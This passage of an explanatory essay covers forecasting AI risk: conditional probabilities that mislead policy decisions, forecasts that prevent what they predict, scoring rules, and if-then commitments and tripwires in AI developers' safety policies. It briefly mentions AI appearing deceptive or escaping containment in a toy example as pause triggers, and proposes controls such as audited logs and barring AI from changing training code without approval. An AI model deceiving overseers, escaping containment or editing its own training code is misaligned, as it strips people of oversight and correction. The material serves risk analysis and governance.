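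However, an epidemic needs only one attacker. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates for the scenario with AI gives about a million people able to carry out an attack, but only one real attempt about every 18 years. An attacker doesn't need approval from a regulator or an insurer, and could accept a failure rate that would ruin a hospital. Slow institutions can make the harm more likely because they also delay the defences.

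Present AI systems are also much more general than the radiology software that looks for a single finding. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out multi-step tasks. One new model can therefore bring new abilities to many kinds of work at once. Anthropic has announced that the accounting firm KPMG is giving all of its more than 276,000 employees access to Claude. The announcement shows how quickly access can spread, but not how much the employees use Claude or how far their work has changed.

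A forecaster should therefore separate the delay before a risk rises from the wait for the event. Righetti estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic reaches 1.0 per cent once AI has the abilities in the condition, even without wide adoption. At that rate, the chance of an epidemic is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, within five years and 9.6 per cent within ten, and the median wait is 69 years. Such a long wait would look like slow diffusion, even though the risk had been at its full level since the condition was met.

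For risks of this kind, the forecast should give a starting date and a yearly probability instead of a window based on the history of electricity. The starting date could be when the public first gets access to a capable model, or when someone releases one whose safeguards users can remove. The invented forecast about automated research should also assume a short delay, because the AI companies that build such systems would be the first to use them.

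### When a conditional probability misleads a decision

An accurate conditional probability can mislead someone who is deciding whether to bring the condition about. Suppose a government is considering a safety law for AI developers. It is more likely to pass the law if it has evidence that AI is dangerous, so the law's passage would be a sign of danger.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI systems are dangerous. If they are, the chance of a serious incident is 20 per cent without the law and 10 per cent with it. If they aren't, the chances are 2 and 1 per cent. The law halves the risk either way. The government, which has seen secret evidence, has an 80 per cent chance of passing the law if the systems are dangerous and a 10 per cent chance if they aren't.

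| | Law passes | Law does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI systems are dangerous | 77% | 9% |
| Chance of a serious incident, given what the government did | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Chance of a serious incident, if a coin toss had decided | 3.7% | 7.4% |

A forecaster who reports a risk of 8.0 per cent if the law passes and 3.6 per cent if it doesn't is exactly right, and would get excellent scores over many such cases. But a minister who took the difference between these figures to be the law's effect would reject a law that halves the risk.

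Some defenders of using conditional betting markets for decisions reply that hidden information causes the problem. If forecasters know everything the government knows when it decides, they can't learn anything new from the decision. In the example, the government could publish its evidence and ask for forecasts given that evidence. The forecasters would then report 10 against 20 per cent, or 1 against 2, and the law would look as useful as it is. This works if the government can measure the common cause and publish the result, but not if it has to keep the evidence secret.

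Letting the market make the decision creates a different distortion. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to be good, with a 90 per cent chance of working, or bad, with a 10 per cent chance. A bettor would value a bet that pays $1 if it works at 50 cents. But if the government adopts the safeguard only when the bet's price ends up high, and cancels all bets otherwise, she can pay more, because she will get her money back if other bettors discover that the safeguard is bad and the price falls.

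One reply is that this mostly affects options that are unlikely to win. A bettor whose purchases might get a bad safeguard adopted would lose money if it were, so she has a reason to be careful. That may protect the market's choice of the best option, but it doesn't make the probabilities for the other options reliable.

A funder can avoid both problems by choosing a few projects at random and scoring only the forecasts for those, but a government can't pass a national law at random.

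In the forecast about automated research, an incident has a 15 per cent chance if a system passes the test by 2028 and a 5 per cent chance if none does. A pass would also suggest that the whole field was advancing quickly, which could cause incidents in other ways. So the 10-point difference does not measure how much risk a ban on automated research would remove. Conditional trees have the same limitation, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal.

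### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning about AI may lead people to add safeguards that prevent the predicted harm. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so proves wrong. In some such situations, no single probability can be right.

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever the forecast risk of an AI-enabled attack is above 1 per cent. The true risk is 2 per cent without the safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Any forecast above 1 per cent lowers the risk to 0.5 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 2 per cent, so no single number can be an accurate forecast.

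Giving a separate probability for each case avoids this problem, as it would have for Hinton. The forecaster can say "2 per cent without the safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them", and both figures remain right whatever the regulator does, unless the warning also gives someone the idea for an attack.

But ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward a false forecast that influences which branch happens, as the example of the funding agency showed. For a forecast f and a true probability p, the expected Brier score is

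(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Steering the decision towards the more predictable branch shrinks the second part.

Besides random choice, Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies, one of which is to pay the forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The forecaster then has a reason to want the better option chosen, and the payment for accuracy rewards correct probabilities. This remedy again requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the decision.

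The other remedy is to score an estimate of the forecaster's error that excludes the outcome's own unpredictability. With two independent outcomes of the same kind, each recorded as 1 or 0, an evaluator can multiply (f − first outcome) by (f − second outcome), where f is the forecast. On average, the product equals (f − p)², where p is the true probability, so the forecaster no longer benefits from steering towards a predictable branch. This method requires repeated outcomes under the same conditions, which evaluators could get for laboratory trials or attempted cyberattacks but not for a single year's risk of an epidemic.

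The payment remedy doesn't need repetition, but someone would have to put a value on avoiding a disaster and pay the forecaster according to what happened. With a 1 per cent risk, the forecaster would be paid for a good outcome in most years, whatever the advice. Neither remedy solves the problem for rare catastrophes, but the two-branch wording is still worth using because it takes no extra effort.

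### From a forecast to a rule for action

A government or company can't wait for an epidemic to confirm a forecast before it adds safeguards. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes rules that take effect earlier. A developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still support the same rule, because those who think it is far off expect the rule to impose little burden before then.

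The rule works only if evaluators can detect the tripwire in time. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and a trial takes six months to run and analyse, the warning has to come eighteen months before the capability does. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire. Simple tests can show that a weak model is far from it, but a strong model can pass them without having reached it.

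To narrow this gap, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, an AI model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological or chemical weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could still offer reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as though the model may well have the dangerous capability.

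The first serious use of such rules showed that test results can leave the level of risk unclear. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But the tests don't establish that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory trial ends, developers have stronger models. Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that more than nine months later there was still no compelling evidence of high risk, and that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake.

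Action can still make sense under this kind of uncertainty. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year under the full condition at about $100 billion. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that a model meets the condition, and a safeguard would halve the added risk, the safeguard is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion a year. Classifiers that block dangerous requests may well cost less than that. A long pause in AI development could cost far more, so it would need stronger evidence.

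Anthropic has since loosened its commitments. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect from July 2026, lists capability thresholds with two sets of protections for each. Anthropic plans to carry out one set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the other, more demanding set for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

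GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it won't follow. It counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic and is married to its president, says the earlier rules produced stronger protection against misuse than the company would otherwise have achieved. That is a benefit, but it doesn't address the worry that a company can rewrite a rule when following it becomes burdensome.

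*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes rules that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared deceptive or escaped from containment in a toy example, and argues that developers should now honour them. The argument has some merit, since people do get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But an escape in a toy example is a poor trigger for a pause, because it may show little about what a system could do outside the test.

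Using several thresholds would help with both problems. In the forecast about automated research, the condition was that an AI system completes 20 of the 40 projects. A developer could commit to having its logs audited once a system completes 10, and to keeping AI from changing training code without human approval once a system completes 15. If the evaluator can't tell whether a system has reached a threshold, the developer should have to act as if it has. The audits, which are the less burdensome protection, would then begin before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.
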